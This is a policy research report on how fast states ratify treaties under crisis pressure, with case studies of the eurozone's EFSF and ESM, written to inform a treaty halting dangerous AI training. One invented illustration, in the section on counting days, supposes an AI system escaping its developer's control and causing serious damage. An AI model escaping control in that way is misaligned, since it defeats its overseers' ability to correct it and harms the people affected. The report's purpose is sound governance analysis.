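# How quickly states have ratified international agreements under crisis pressure

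## How ratification works and how long it usually takes

A state ratifies a treaty when it tells the other parties that it accepts the treaty as binding, usually by depositing a document with an agreed custodian. Ratification tends to come months or years after signing, so an emergency agreement to halt dangerous AI training might not be ratified in time to matter.

Much of treaty design depends on how quickly states can ratify an agreement under crisis pressure. States could write and ratify the agreement once a crisis has begun (crisis ratification), or they could bind themselves beforehand to an obligation that lies dormant until a defined trigger occurs (advance ratification). Proposals for a conditional halt treaty call for advance ratification. Waiting makes sense only if parliaments and governments can move much faster than they normally do, so this section starts with the normal pace.

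### One treaty, stage by stage

The High Seas Treaty, a United Nations agreement to protect marine life in waters outside any country's jurisdiction, went through every stage of the process before entering into force in January 2026.

For the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (BBNJ), negotiation was by far the longest stage. States talked for nearly two decades, and Germany's Federal Environment Ministry, in *UN BBNJ Agreement*, dates the UN negotiations on the text from 2018. Adoption, which settles the final wording but does not bind any state, followed on 19 June 2023, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's bulletin *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025).

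The treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2023. Signature is a government's formal endorsement of the text, but it usually does not yet bind the state. A signatory does have one light duty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Elsig and Milewicz discuss this duty in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*.

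Each government then seeks a parliamentary vote to approve ratification, if its constitution requires one. It deposits its instrument of ratification only after getting any approval it needs. Palau was the first to deposit its instrument, on 22 January 2024, four months after the treaty opened for signature.

The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications to enter into force. Morocco and Sierra Leone carried the count past that number on 19 September 2025, as UN Geneva reported in *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). By then 145 states had signed and 61 had ratified. The text required a further wait of 120 days, so the treaty became binding on 17 January 2026. The *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, run by the High Seas Alliance, a coalition of ocean groups, gives the same date. The treaty took 850 days from opening for signature to entry into force. It had wide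 support and did not need ratification by any organised bloc of great powers.

### Why the slowest required party sets the date

The High Seas Treaty could enter into force once any 60 states had ratified it, so slow governments could not delay it. Germany, Canada and Australia deposited their instruments of ratification only in September 2026, eight months after the treaty entered into force and in the same week that it reached 100 parties, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

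Some treaties can enter into force only after particular states ratify them. A treaty between two states needs both, so it enters into force when the second one ratifies. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2011), a large study of investment treaties, makes a "weakest link" assumption that the partner with the higher legislative hurdles determines the timing. The United States and Russia, for example, signed an investment treaty in 1992. The US Senate approved it quickly, but the Russian Duma did not, and the treaty was still not in force almost twenty years later.

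The same logic applies to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has many parties. It cannot take effect unless certain key states ratify it, including the United States and India, according to IPS News. President Clinton signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty was still not in force when the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies published *Correcting the Most Serious Mistake* (2022).

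Each additional state whose ratification is required makes it less likely that a treaty will take effect quickly. Suppose a treaty needs five named states and each has an 80% chance of ratifying within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five ratify within the year is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten such states, it drops to about 11%. Real decisions are not independent, and a shared emergency might well lead them all to ratify sooner, which would raise the odds. But one parliament in recess or one government in collapse is enough to hold up the treaty. An AI halt would probably need named parties, since a halt that left out a country able to train the most dangerous systems would give the others little reason to stop.

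### Who has to approve

*An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, a statistical study of how the United States handles multilateral treaties, describes the steps to ratification. After signature, the president decides whether to send the treaty to the Senate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then decides whether to recommend it, the full Senate debates it, and at least two-thirds must vote in favour. Only then can the president deposit the instrument of ratification. A treaty can stop at any of these steps, and many stop because the president does not send them to the Senate.

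Under the two-thirds rule, 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 vote. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, a margin the Stimson Center called "seemingly comfortable", but eight senators switching sides would have defeated the treaty. In practice, a treaty can need even more support. Senator Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that treaties had faced a standard approaching unanimity for more than a decade because Senate leaders would not spend floor time overcoming narrow objections.

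The United States can also make an executive agreement, which has the same force in international law as a treaty but does not need the Senate's two-thirds vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Senate, divides executive agreements into three kinds: those that Congress authorises or approves by ordinary legislation, those made under an earlier treaty, and those that rest on the president's own constitutional powers. The third kind can be very quick because Congress does not have to vote on the agreement, though the president may still need legislation and money to carry it out.

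China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to decide whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee has fewer than 200 members and normally meets every two months. It can approve an agreement negotiated by the State Council, China's cabinet, by a majority of its members. Delays tend to arise before the vote, from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies, according to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. If that is right, the formal procedure sets only a loose lower limit on how long China would take to ratify, and most of the uncertainty is about how soon its leadership settles on a position.

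The United Kingdom requires the least legislative involvement. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify it without a vote if neither house objects. If the House of Commons resolves against ratification, ministers must explain why the treaty should still be ratified and wait another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can repeat its objection indefinitely. The House of Lords can object but cannot block ratification. Twenty-one sitting days take more than a calendar month, and a summer recess can extend the wait to three months, although the Act lets ministers skip it in exceptional cases. If a treaty requires changes to domestic law, Parliament must also pass an ordinary Act to make them.

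Germany's process falls between the British and American ones. Article 59 of its Basic Law requires parliament to pass a statute approving important political treaties and those that touch on federal legislation. The Bundestag votes, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) takes part, and the federal president signs. A simple majority is normally enough, but a treaty that alters the substance of the constitution needs two-thirds in both chambers. Although these requirements are not especially onerous, Germany took three years to join the High Seas Treaty after it opened for signature, so formal hurdles do not explain all of the time taken.

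### Two ways of counting the days

Claims about fast ratification are often based on different starting dates. Signature-to-force time is the number of days from a treaty's signature to its entry into force. Trigger-to-force time is the number of days from the event that created the pressure to the treaty's entry into force, so it includes drafting and negotiation.

In an invented case, an AI system escapes its developer's control on 1 March and does serious damage before engineers shut it down. Governments argue for three weeks about what happened, open talks on 22 March and sign a treaty on 29 June. Every parliament whose approval is needed gives the treaty priority. The last required state deposits its ratification on 19 July, and the treaty enters into force on 29 July, after a ten-day waiting period. Its signature-to-force time is 30 days, which would be extraordinarily fast, but its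 trigger-to-force time is 150 days. The trigger-to-force time is what matters to anyone worried about what other developers do with similar systems in the meantime, and faster parliaments could have shortened it by at most a month.

When a shock revives a treaty that states signed years earlier, the time from signature to entry into force is long, but the time from the shock to entry into force is short because the treaty had already been drafted.

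### How long states usually take

The largest body of evidence comes from bilateral investment treaties, under which two countries promise legal protection to each other's investors. Haftel and Thompson collected 2,595 of them, signed between 1959 and 2007 by 176 states, and counted the months from signature to entry into force. These treaties have similar texts, so differences in timing mostly reflect the countries rather than the content.

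Both countries ratified about half of bilateral investment treaties within two years. Of those that had entered into force by 2007, more than 90% did so within five years. Others can remain pending almost indefinitely. According to a UN inventory, a quarter of signed investment treaties, more than 600, were not in force at the end of 2005. One that France and Chad signed in 1960 was still pending 47 years later. Of the treaties not in force by 2007, however, two-fifths were less than five years old. Countries also differ enormously. All 15 of Japan's treaties had entered into force, while Brazil had ratified none of the 14 it had signed.

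Treaties with many parties take longer to ratify, at least in the environmental field. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, reports an analysis by Bertram Spector which found that international environmental agreements took an average of close to six years to ratify. Agreements on complicated issues took longer, and those that involved business interests able to organise against them probably did too.

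In *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics*, Koubi, Bernauer and colleagues (2010) tracked year by year whether each of 180 countries ratified each of 255 environmental treaties. In the first years after a treaty opened, the hazard rate, meaning the chance that a country that had not yet ratified would do so in a given year, was about 2%.

If the yearly hazard rate *h* (the chance that a country that has not yet ratified will do so that year) stays constant, the share of countries that have ratified after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 2%, just under 10% would have ratified after five years, 18% after ten, and half only after 34. The data fit the early part of this curve quite well, with the average treaty having 3 ratifications after one year, 8 after two and 17 after five. Ratification is then slower than the formula predicts, because the rate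 falls to about 1% from the fourth year on, and states that have not ratified early become less and less likely to ratify at all.

The 2% figure is based on pairing every treaty with every sovereign state, so a landlocked Asian country counts as not having ratified an agreement about pollution in the North-East Atlantic. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that an interested state ratifies in a given year, but it does show that most governments take no action on most treaties in most years.

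In the United States the average wait is shorter, but waits vary widely between treaties. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* follows 352 multilateral treaties signed after 1945 that were still awaiting action at some point after 1967. On average, presidents took 1.8 years to send a treaty to the Senate, and ratification took two years. The standard deviations were about four years or more, and the longest waits exceeded forty years. The United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the treaties.

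### What slows them down

Legislative voting rules affect ratification, though not uniformly. Haftel and Thompson scored each country from zero, where the executive needs no legislative approval, to three, where it needs a supermajority, and gave each treaty the higher of its two partners' scores. Their model predicts that nearly all treaties scoring zero enter into force within five years, compared with only about half where both chambers of a legislature must approve. In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, Spilker and Koubi (2016) studied 220 environmental treaties and about 160 countries between 1950 and 2000. They found that requiring ordinary legislative approval made no significant difference to the chance of ratification, but requiring a supermajority cut the odds by about a third.

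Senate floor time may matter as much as votes. The US study argues that many treaties stall for lack of floor time rather than lack of support. "Treaties don't have a constituency," a State Department official told its researchers, and a president with a friendly Congress has other priorities for the Senate's time. Consistent with this, presidents took longer to send treaties to the Senate when their party held more seats in Congress, with an increase of one standard deviation in seats adding roughly a year. Treaties also fared better in years when domestic legislation had stalled. In the last year of a president's second term, the Senate approved more than twice as many treaties as in years without an election.

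A crisis can quickly end a delay caused by neglect, because it puts the treaty at the top of the agenda, but if a third of the Senate objects to the substance, the crisis must also change minds. Korula cites a similar list of causes from the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang: red tape, lack of public interest, opposition from industry, and circumstances that have changed since the negotiations ended. An emergency would probably remove the first two, but industry opposition to a halt in AI training might well grow as a halt became more likely.

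Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and found that states which took a fuller part in negotiations were more likely to sign, but not reliably more likely to ratify. They argue that diplomats grow attached to a text they helped write and persuade their governments to sign it, but have little influence once it reaches parliament. Established western democracies dominated the list of top signers, while the newer democracies of eastern Europe led the list of top ratifiers. So if many states signed an AI treaty after a disaster, that would be weak evidence of how soon it would bind any of them.

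### Does the design of a treaty make a difference?

A treaty that halts AI training would have to be strict and precise, and states would want a way to check that others were complying. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether these features slow ratification.

Spilker and Koubi find that states are less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, which they define as those with at least two of three features: quantified targets, provisions for monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Hard treaties had almost 24% lower odds of ratification in a given year than soft ones. A soft treaty that needed only a simple majority was more than twice as likely to be ratified as a hard treaty that needed a supermajority.

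Weapons treaties, which are more similar to an AI halt, show a different pattern. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, examined how long states took to join such treaties between 1976 and 2020. They distinguished between obligation (how firmly a treaty binds states), precision (how exactly it specifies conduct) and delegation (how far it gives monitoring or interpretation to an outside body). Strong obligations slowed ratification, while precision and delegation sped it up. One plausible explanation is that governments give up a weapon more readily when the text leaves rivals no room to reinterpret their commitments and an independent body monitors them. Rivalries with other states also slowed ratification, but the evidence that alliances sped it up was weak.

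Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of agreement design on the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. Using the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 128 arms control agreements, they compared this gap with the number of verification mechanisms in each agreement, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, and whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which is consistent with the result on delegation.

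That null result deserves less weight than the paper gives it in calling it the most confident finding. The work came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026. The gap is concentrated in a handful of agreements, which leaves little variation for a statistical test to explain. Some of the counts are also out of date. The database shows 33 states that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while UN records now show 25. The gap measures whether states ratified, not how long they took, so a treaty that every signatory ratified after fifteen years would show no gap. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows a gap of 100% only because its negotiators made it a political agreement to avoid needing Senate approval.

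The team argues that domestic politics drives the gap. This claim rests on earlier literature and individual cases, because the database has no measure of domestic politics, but the other studies give it considerable support. The team points out that the longer a treaty waits, the more likely an election is to replace the government that signed it. They also raise a difficulty specific to AI. Tougher inspections do not seem to reduce membership in arms control treaties, partly because armies, unlike companies, cannot move to a country with looser rules. Parliaments asked to approve a strict AI treaty would hear that companies might leave.

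Relations between the parties probably affect the speed of ratification more than drafting does. In Haftel and Thompson's model, pairs of countries that voted most alike at the United Nations all had their investment treaties in force within 20 months. Pairs whose voting was somewhat less aligned than average took about 40 months. An AI halt would almost certainly require the agreement of the United States and China, which are rivals and vote differently at the UN.

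### Emergencies in the data

These studies were not designed to measure how crises affect ratification. The models of Haftel and Thompson and of Spilker and Koubi include constitutions, party politics, national wealth and treaty texts, but no variable that marks a treaty as the product of an emergency. Haftel and Thompson also fix every variable at its value in the year of signature. If a shock two years later led both parliaments to ratify, their analysis would show a quick ratification but not the reason for it.

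Every duration above also starts at signature, adoption or the opening of the treaty, so the studies measure roughly the time from signature to entry into force, not how long drafting takes under pressure. They leave out crises after which governments negotiated but signed nothing, which an estimate of how often emergencies produce binding agreements would need to count as failures. Yearly data are too coarse to distinguish a parliament that approves a treaty in five days from one that takes eleven months. The studies also largely omit the fastest legal routes. The US study excludes executive agreements, and a treaty that states apply provisionally still counts as pending until it enters into force.

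The data show that states can ratify quickly under existing rules. Some of the investment treaties entered into force in the month they were signed. In 2003, the United States signed protocols admitting several new members to NATO in March, the president sent them to the Senate in April, and the Senate consented in May, under the same two-thirds requirement that has delayed other treaties for decades.

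An emergency could make such speed either more or less likely. Haftel and Thompson found that ratification goes faster where governments can foresee objections, because they sound out legislators and partners while the text can still be changed and avoid signing what they cannot get ratified. An emergency gives parliaments a reason to hurry, but it also takes away the weeks in which a government would normally discover that its own parliament, or another country's, is going to refuse.

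## The eurozone's temporary rescue fund, 2010–2011

The eurozone debt crisis put parliaments under a kind of pressure that the large studies of ratification leave out. In 2010 and 2011, governments asked legislators to approve very large financial commitments to other countries within days or weeks, and legislators mostly did. At first, governments avoided a treaty by setting up a company in Luxembourg, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), and parliaments passed laws guaranteeing its debts.

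### The crisis and the Greek loans

Eurozone countries share a currency but borrow separately, so investors who doubt that one government will repay can charge it more interest or stop lending to it. Greece had to correct the figure for its 2009 budget deficit from 5% of national output to almost 13%, and its debt was heading for 125% of output, more than twice the EU's reference level of 60%. Borrowing costs rose across southern Europe. Governments feared contagion, in which trouble in one country scares investors away from others. Ireland and Portugal did later need rescues.

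The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 September 2011* (2011), Germany's main ruling on the first rescues, gives the dates of the steps leading to the Greek loans. EU leaders promised on 11 February 2010 to act if necessary, and eurozone leaders offered Greece loans on 25 March, but neither statement calmed investors for long. Finance ministers settled the structure of the loans on 11 April. Greece asked for the money on 23 April, and on 2 May the other eurozone states agreed to lend up to €80 billion alongside €30 billion from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

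Germany's share of the loans to Greece was €22.4 billion. KfW, a state-owned development bank, would lend the money, and a federal guarantee would cover KfW's losses if Greece did not repay. The Bundestag passed the law authorising that guarantee on 7 May, five days after the deal and 14 days after Greece's request. The whole process took longer, since ministers had designed the scheme nearly four weeks before the Bundestag's approval and leaders had made their first pledge in February, 85 days before it.

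### A company instead of a treaty

Eurozone leaders met in Brussels on the evening of the German vote and asked for a wider defence, which finance ministers agreed on Sunday 9 May. An EU regulation provided part of it, but the EU itself could borrow only up to €60 billion. According to the Council of the European Union's *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Euro Area* (2010), eurozone governments covered most of the rest by committing up to €440 billion through a special purpose vehicle (a company with a single task) that would expire after three years. They did so "pursuant to their national constitutional requirements", so each country had to approve its own share.

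Governments had good reasons at this point to avoid a treaty and use a company, which needed only shareholders and articles of association. To found a new international institution, they would have had to agree on its powers, voting rules and capital before signing, then wait for ratification across the eurozone. Placing the fund inside the EU would have raised another problem, because the EU's treaties bar member states from taking on one another's debts, and every member must ratify changes to those treaties.

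The EFSF would sell bonds to investors and lend the proceeds to a government in trouble, on condition that the government carried out an agreed economic programme. The other eurozone states guaranteed the bonds in proportion to their shares in the European Central Bank's capital. They would have to pay only if the EFSF could not.

For most governments, the domestic step was a guarantee law. Germany's authorised the finance ministry to guarantee up to €123 billion until 30 June 2013, and 20% more if the budget committee agreed. The Bundestag passed it on 21 May, 12 days after the deal. The Bundesrat cleared it the same day, and it became law on 22 May. Ireland passed a similar law. Its long title, as given in the Law Reform Commission's *European Financial Stability Facility Act 2010* (2010), covers both Irish participation in the company and the state's guarantees.

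Parliaments usually vote on an agreement after it is signed, but the Bundestag voted 17 days before ministers signed the EFSF's framework agreement, when only a draft existed. The law it passed partly made up for this by requiring the government to submit the agreement to the budget committee before giving any guarantees.

On 7 June Luxembourg founded the company alone, and the finance ministers of all 16 eurozone states signed the framework agreement the same day. The other 15 states could take up their shares later. Their governments had only to send a letter, by fax and then by registered post, confirming that they had completed their national procedures, and this letter served in place of an instrument of ratification.

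The EFSF (2010) framework agreement also based its thresholds for entry into force on states' shares of the guarantees. It could bind the states that had confirmed it once there were five, with two-thirds of the guarantees between them. No state had to issue a guarantee until countries with 90% of the total had confirmed, so the company's existence on 7 June did not mean it could already lend. Greece did not count towards the 90% because it was already receiving help. Only Germany, France, Italy and Spain each had a large enough share to delay the guarantees alone.

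Agence Europe's *Eurozone's financial stability mechanism is in place* reported that once the guarantees were available, governments did not need to return to their parliaments each time they used the fund. The EFSF is a partial precedent for advance ratification because parliaments approved a capped commitment once, and governments could then activate it for a particular country by unanimous decision. German judges later objected to parts of this arrangement.

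### Enlarging the fund

By mid-2011 the EFSF had lent to Ireland and Portugal, but its guarantees were too small to support €440 billion in loans at the top credit rating. Finance ministers completed legal texts on 20 June that raised the guarantees to about €780 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European rescue fund* (2011). Guarantors would cover 165% of each bond issue instead of 120%. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had stopped giving new guarantees, which left €726 billion from the other states, enough to back €440 billion in bonds at the new rate.

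Leaders went further on 21 July, agreeing to expand the fund's powers. Under the amended agreement (EFSF, 2011), it could also offer precautionary credit lines, lend to governments that needed to rescue their banks, and buy government bonds, either directly from the issuing state or from investors on the secondary market.

This time all 17 eurozone members, including Estonia, which had adopted the euro in January, had to agree to change the framework agreement. In Germany, the governing parties did not introduce their bill until 5 September, 46 days after the leaders' deal. The resulting law, which raised the German ceiling to €211 billion, is dated 9 October, 80 days after the deal, compared with 12 days for the Bundestag's vote in May 2010. Agence Europe's *Agreement on unattractive collateral for Finland* reported that Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the eurozone's finance ministers,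 said in early October that only the Netherlands and Slovakia had still to ratify.

### Slovakia's two votes

Slovakia provided just under 1% of the guarantees. It could not have stopped the fund from starting in 2010, but it could block the 2011 enlargement for everyone.

Freedom and Solidarity, the second-largest party in Slovak Prime Minister Iveta Radičová's centre-right coalition, opposed the fund. Its leader, Richard Sulík, who was also the speaker of parliament, had warned two months earlier that he would do everything he could to stop the plan, which he called "a straight road to complete socialism" (Kovacheva, 2011, *Slovakia Rejected the EFSF Changes, the Government Collapsed*). Radičová tried to force the party into line by making the vote on 11 October a confidence vote in her government.

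Radičová lost the vote, with 55 of the 124 deputies present in favour, nine against and 60 abstaining, according to the German broadcaster DW (2011). Approval needed 76 votes, a majority of the full 150-seat chamber (The Slovak Spectator, *Parliament fails to approve bailout fund*, 2011). Her government was the first in the eurozone to fall over opposition to bailing out indebted countries.

As the Slovak government fell, its finance minister, Ivan Mikloš, said that parliament could still approve the plan by the end of the week (Santa and Lopatka, 2011, *Slovak parliament rejects euro rescue fund in first vote*). On Wednesday 12 October, parties from the outgoing coalition reached a deal with the opposition. The caretaker cabinet approved the agreement again and sent it back to parliament, according to SITA's *President Gasparovic Ratified Enhanced Euro Bailout Fund*. On Thursday, deputies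 passed it by what DW called an overwhelming margin, and President Ivan Gašparovič then ratified it. The left-wing opposition party Smer voted for it after securing an early election on 10 March, according to Novinite's *Slovakia Finally Approves Euro Rescue Mechanism* (2011).

The fund probably had majority support from the start. Only nine deputies had voted against it, and the opposition's terms concerned the election rather than the guarantees. Radičová gave Smer a reason to withhold its support when she tied her government's survival to the vote, but Smer was willing to give that support two days later. The crisis helped make a second vote urgent, but the quick reversal depended on the opposition having no firm objection to the agreement and being able to trade its votes for an election. If Smer had shared Sulík's view, the other 16 countries would have had to redesign the enlargement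 or go without it.

The EFSF (2011) announced on 13 October that all 17 states had approved the changes. It still needed written confirmation from each state, and the amendments entered into force on 18 October, according to a later EFSF statement. That was 89 days after the leaders' deal and 120 days after ministers had finished the first set of legal texts. More than half of the 89 days had passed before the German bill reached parliament, so the Slovak crisis accounts for very little of the total time.

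### What the German court accepted and refused

Opponents of the rescues had gone to court in Germany while the fund was still being set up. On 9 June 2010, two days after the EFSF was created, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend German participation (*Application for a temporary injunction to prevent the euro rescue package unsuccessful*, 2010). Germany could therefore issue guarantees before the court ruled on whether its guarantee law was constitutional. The full judgment came on 7 September 2011, more than 15 months after the law was passed.

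The court upheld both the Greek guarantee law and the EFSF law. Parliament had limited the sums and stated their purpose. For the EFSF, it had also set a deadline and conditions. The judges left it to legislators to decide whether Germany could bear losses of up to about €170 billion.

Germany's 2010 law required the government to "endeavour to reach agreement" with parliament's budget committee before giving guarantees. The Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this as a duty to obtain the committee's prior consent. If there were compelling reasons, ministers could still act first and then justify themselves to the committee without delay.

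The judgment also limited future commitments. The Bundestag must specifically approve each large rescue, and it cannot agree to automatic and unlimited liability that it could no longer control once triggered. Germany also cannot join a permanent treaty mechanism that amounts to accepting liability for other states' free decisions. Breidthardt (2011) wrote in the Reuters report *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts* that the ruling might make it harder for Europe to deliver aid swiftly.

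The law of October 2011 was meant to combine closer parliamentary control with speed. It required the Bundestag to approve each rescue, but in urgent or confidential cases nine members of the budget committee could approve it on behalf of all 620 members. The law presumed that precautionary credit lines, bank rescues and bond purchases on the secondary market were urgent or confidential, and the government could claim the same for other measures. A country's first application for an ordinary loan still had to go to the full chamber.

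The Bundestag elected the panel's nine members on 26 October 2011. A day later the Federal Constitutional Court barred them from acting until it had ruled on a complaint by two Bundestag members excluded from the panel. The Bundestag defended the panel by arguing that contagion could spread within days or even hours. The government, which joined the case in support of the Bundestag, pointed out that yields on Italian government bonds had risen by almost one per cent in a single day.

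The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 28 February 2012* (2012) allowed the panel to act only on purchases of bonds on the secondary market. The judges accepted that news of a planned purchase could defeat it, and that even the fact that parliament was discussing one therefore had to stay secret. Credit lines and bank rescues did not need such secrecy, because a country had to apply openly for a credit line, and a bank rescue could begin only after private investors and the national government had failed to raise the money.

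The judges rejected urgency as a reason to exclude most members of parliament. The government had to show that a measure would fail if the full chamber considered it. None of the EFSF's measures met that test, because each needed so much preparation that parliament would have time to meet. The judges also doubted that the nine-member panel could act faster than the 41-member budget committee. The committee had substitutes and needed only 21 members for a quorum, while the panel had no substitutes and might be unable to decide if a few members were away.

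The court did not rule out faster procedures in a real emergency. It cited earlier decisions allowing the government to deploy armed forces provisionally, before parliament has voted, when danger is imminent. It objected to a standing presumption of urgency that shut out 611 elected members without evidence that waiting for them would do harm. The rulings concern the budget, so they do not directly settle how Germany could approve an AI halt. But a German government seeking standing authority to activate one would probably face similar arguments over how precisely parliament had defined the trigger and whether parliament kept any control afterwards.

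### Where the speed came from, and its price

Although the fund was set up as a company, Germany still needed parliament to pass a guarantee law. This is a federal statute that passes by simple majority, much like the statute that approves most treaties. Slovakia put the 2011 amendments through cabinet, parliament and president, which is nearly its usual procedure for ratifying a treaty.

The larger time savings in 2010 came from carrying out steps in parallel. The Bundestag voted while lawyers were still drafting, Luxembourg founded the company before the other shareholders were ready, and the guarantees could start without the slower small states. The fund's later enlargement had the same legal form but needed approval from all 17 countries, and it took almost three months. This suggests that the threshold for entry into force mattered at least as much as the decision to avoid a treaty.

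In return, governments accepted a temporary fund. The EFSF could not enter into new loan agreements after 30 June 2013, so they had about three years to replace it. They did so with the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a permanent fund with its own treaty. The EFSF company still exists because its framework agreement stays in force while any of its debts are outstanding, and the Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu describes it as still managing existing loans. The time limit was also one of the features that helped the 2010 law survive in the German court.

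The fund's legal footing was less secure than a treaty's. English law governed its framework agreement, as it might a commercial contract. The EU's Court of Justice handled disputes between states, but Luxembourg's courts handled those between a state and the EFSF, which was a company. *All eyes Luxembourg*, part of the official history published by the successor fund, the ESM, reports that Italy thought the EFSF's directors, who were public officials, might be personally liable if the company defaulted. Governments amended the EU's founding treaties to make clear that a fund like the ESM was lawful. They still set it up by an agreement among themselves, which Vítor Gaspar, a former Portuguese finance minister, told the ESM was quicker than creating an EU institution.

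Guarantees are unusually easy to handle in this way because a parliament can cap the sum and bondholders can enforce the contract in court. An AI halt would require states to restrain companies and let other countries verify this, and states could not delegate those duties to a company like the one in Luxembourg. Negotiators could still follow the order of events from May 2010 by having parliaments approve a narrowly defined commitment while the text is being finished.

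## The European Stability Mechanism treaty of 2012

Eurozone governments wrote a treaty to establish the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the EFSF's permanent successor. All 17 signed the final text on 2 February 2012, and it entered into force 238 days later, on 27 September. EU leaders had agreed to create the fund in December 2010, more than 21 months before the treaty took effect.

### Why a permanent fund needed a treaty

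The EFSF relied on national guarantees, which left its fundraising vulnerable to shifts in market sentiment. The EU's statistical authority also counted those guarantees as government debt. According to the ESM's official history, Klaus Regling, who ran the EFSF and then the ESM, wanted a permanent international institution with the same mandate and tools. Lawsuits in Germany against the first rescues gave governments another reason to give the fund a firmer legal basis.

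The treaty gave the ESM €700 billion in capital. Members would pay in €80 billion and owe the other €620 billion if the fund called for it. This backing let the ESM lend up to €500 billion. Its managing director can call in capital without a vote if the fund would otherwise default on its creditors. The text also gives the ESM legal personality, immunity from lawsuits and exemption from tax in every member state, according to *Gesetz zu dem Vertrag vom 2. Februar 2012* (2012) in Germany's law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt.

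A parliament gives up more control when it approves a treaty commitment like this one than when it passes a budget. In its *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-6-12* (2012), the Supreme Court of Estonia pointed out that legislators can cut planned domestic spending but can change a treaty obligation only if the other parties agree. Like the EFSF's guarantees, the treaty is only a partial precedent for advance ratification, since finance ministers must still vote on each rescue.

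Benjamin Angel, the European Commission official who led the drafting of the treaty, told the ESM that member states could not have been persuaded to put up capital in May 2010, and that the EFSF was needed first to convince them. The ESM's membership has since grown to 21, with Bulgaria joining in June 2026.

### The treaty that nobody ratified

EU leaders endorsed a permanent fund in October 2010, agreed on 17 December that the eurozone should establish one, and settled its main features in March 2011. To write a first draft, Angel spent two days shut in his office reading the statutes of every international financial institution he could find. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, then the youngest of them, was a useful model for staffing and accounting. Ministers cared more about how much they would have to pay and how votes would work, and Regling recalled that the negotiations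 were very intense.

Finance ministers signed the treaty on 11 July 2011, 206 days after the December 2010 decision. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for that text, *Treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism (ESM)*, lists 17 signatures and no ratifications.

The first version of the treaty was out of date within ten days. At the summit of 21 July that expanded the EFSF's powers, leaders decided that the permanent fund should be more flexible too. They met 11 times in 2011, according to the ESM's *Meeting at the opera*, and agreed on further changes on 9 December. An official factsheet, *Treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2012), describes the changes. The first version allowed loans to governments and, as an exception, purchases of bonds directly from the issuing state. The second added the tools agreed for the EFSF in July and made borrowing cheaper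 by dropping a fixed scale of interest margins.

The new text also limited new help from March 2013 to countries that had ratified the fiscal compact, a separate treaty on budget discipline. Leaders brought the fund's planned launch forward from July 2013 to July 2012.

Governments signed the revised treaty on 2 February 2012, 206 days after the first signing. If parliaments had approved the July text within two weeks, they would have ratified a treaty that their leaders had already decided to replace. Fast ratification helps only once negotiators have settled the text, and in a worsening crisis they may have good reasons to keep revising it.

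The drafters tried to avoid the need for further ratifications. Article 19 lets the board of governors, made up of the members' finance ministers, change the fund's list of lending tools without amending the treaty. However, the German law approving the treaty requires the country's representative to reject any such change unless parliament has first authorised it by federal statute.

### Seventeen ratifications

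The table lists each state's ratification date, taken from the Treaty Database's *Treaty establishing the European stability mechanism*. The capital shares come from the treaty's annex, and the last column gives their running total in order of ratification.

| State | Ratified (2012) | Days from signature | Share of capital (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 April | 60 | 20.39 | 20.39 |
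| Greece | 10 May | 98 | 2.82 | 23.20 |
| Slovenia | 30 May | 118 | 0.43 | 23.63 |
| Belgium | 26 June | 145 | 3.48 | 27.11 |
| Cyprus | 28 June | 147 | 0.20 | 27.30 |
| Finland | 29 June | 148 | 1.80 | 29.10 |
| Slovakia | 29 June | 148 | 0.82 | 29.92 |
| Spain | 2 July | 151 | 11.90 | 41.83 |
| Portugal | 4 July | 153 | 2.51 | 44.34 |
| Netherlands | 13 July | 162 | 5.72 | 50.05 |
| Malta | 19 July | 168 | 0.07 | 50.13 |
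| Austria | 30 July | 179 | 2.78 | 52.91 |
| Luxembourg | 31 July | 180 | 0.25 | 53.16 |
| Ireland | 1 August | 181 | 1.59 | 54.75 |
| Italy | 14 September | 225 | 17.91 | 72.67 |
| Germany | 27 September | 238 | 27.15 | 99.81 |
| Estonia | 3 October | 244 | 0.19 | 100.00 |

France ratified more than a month before any other state. A committee of its National Assembly reported on the bill 12 days after signature, and deputies debated it a week later, according to CVCE's *Ratification*, part of an archive on European integration. Even so, France took 60 days to ratify. The median state, Portugal, took 153 days.

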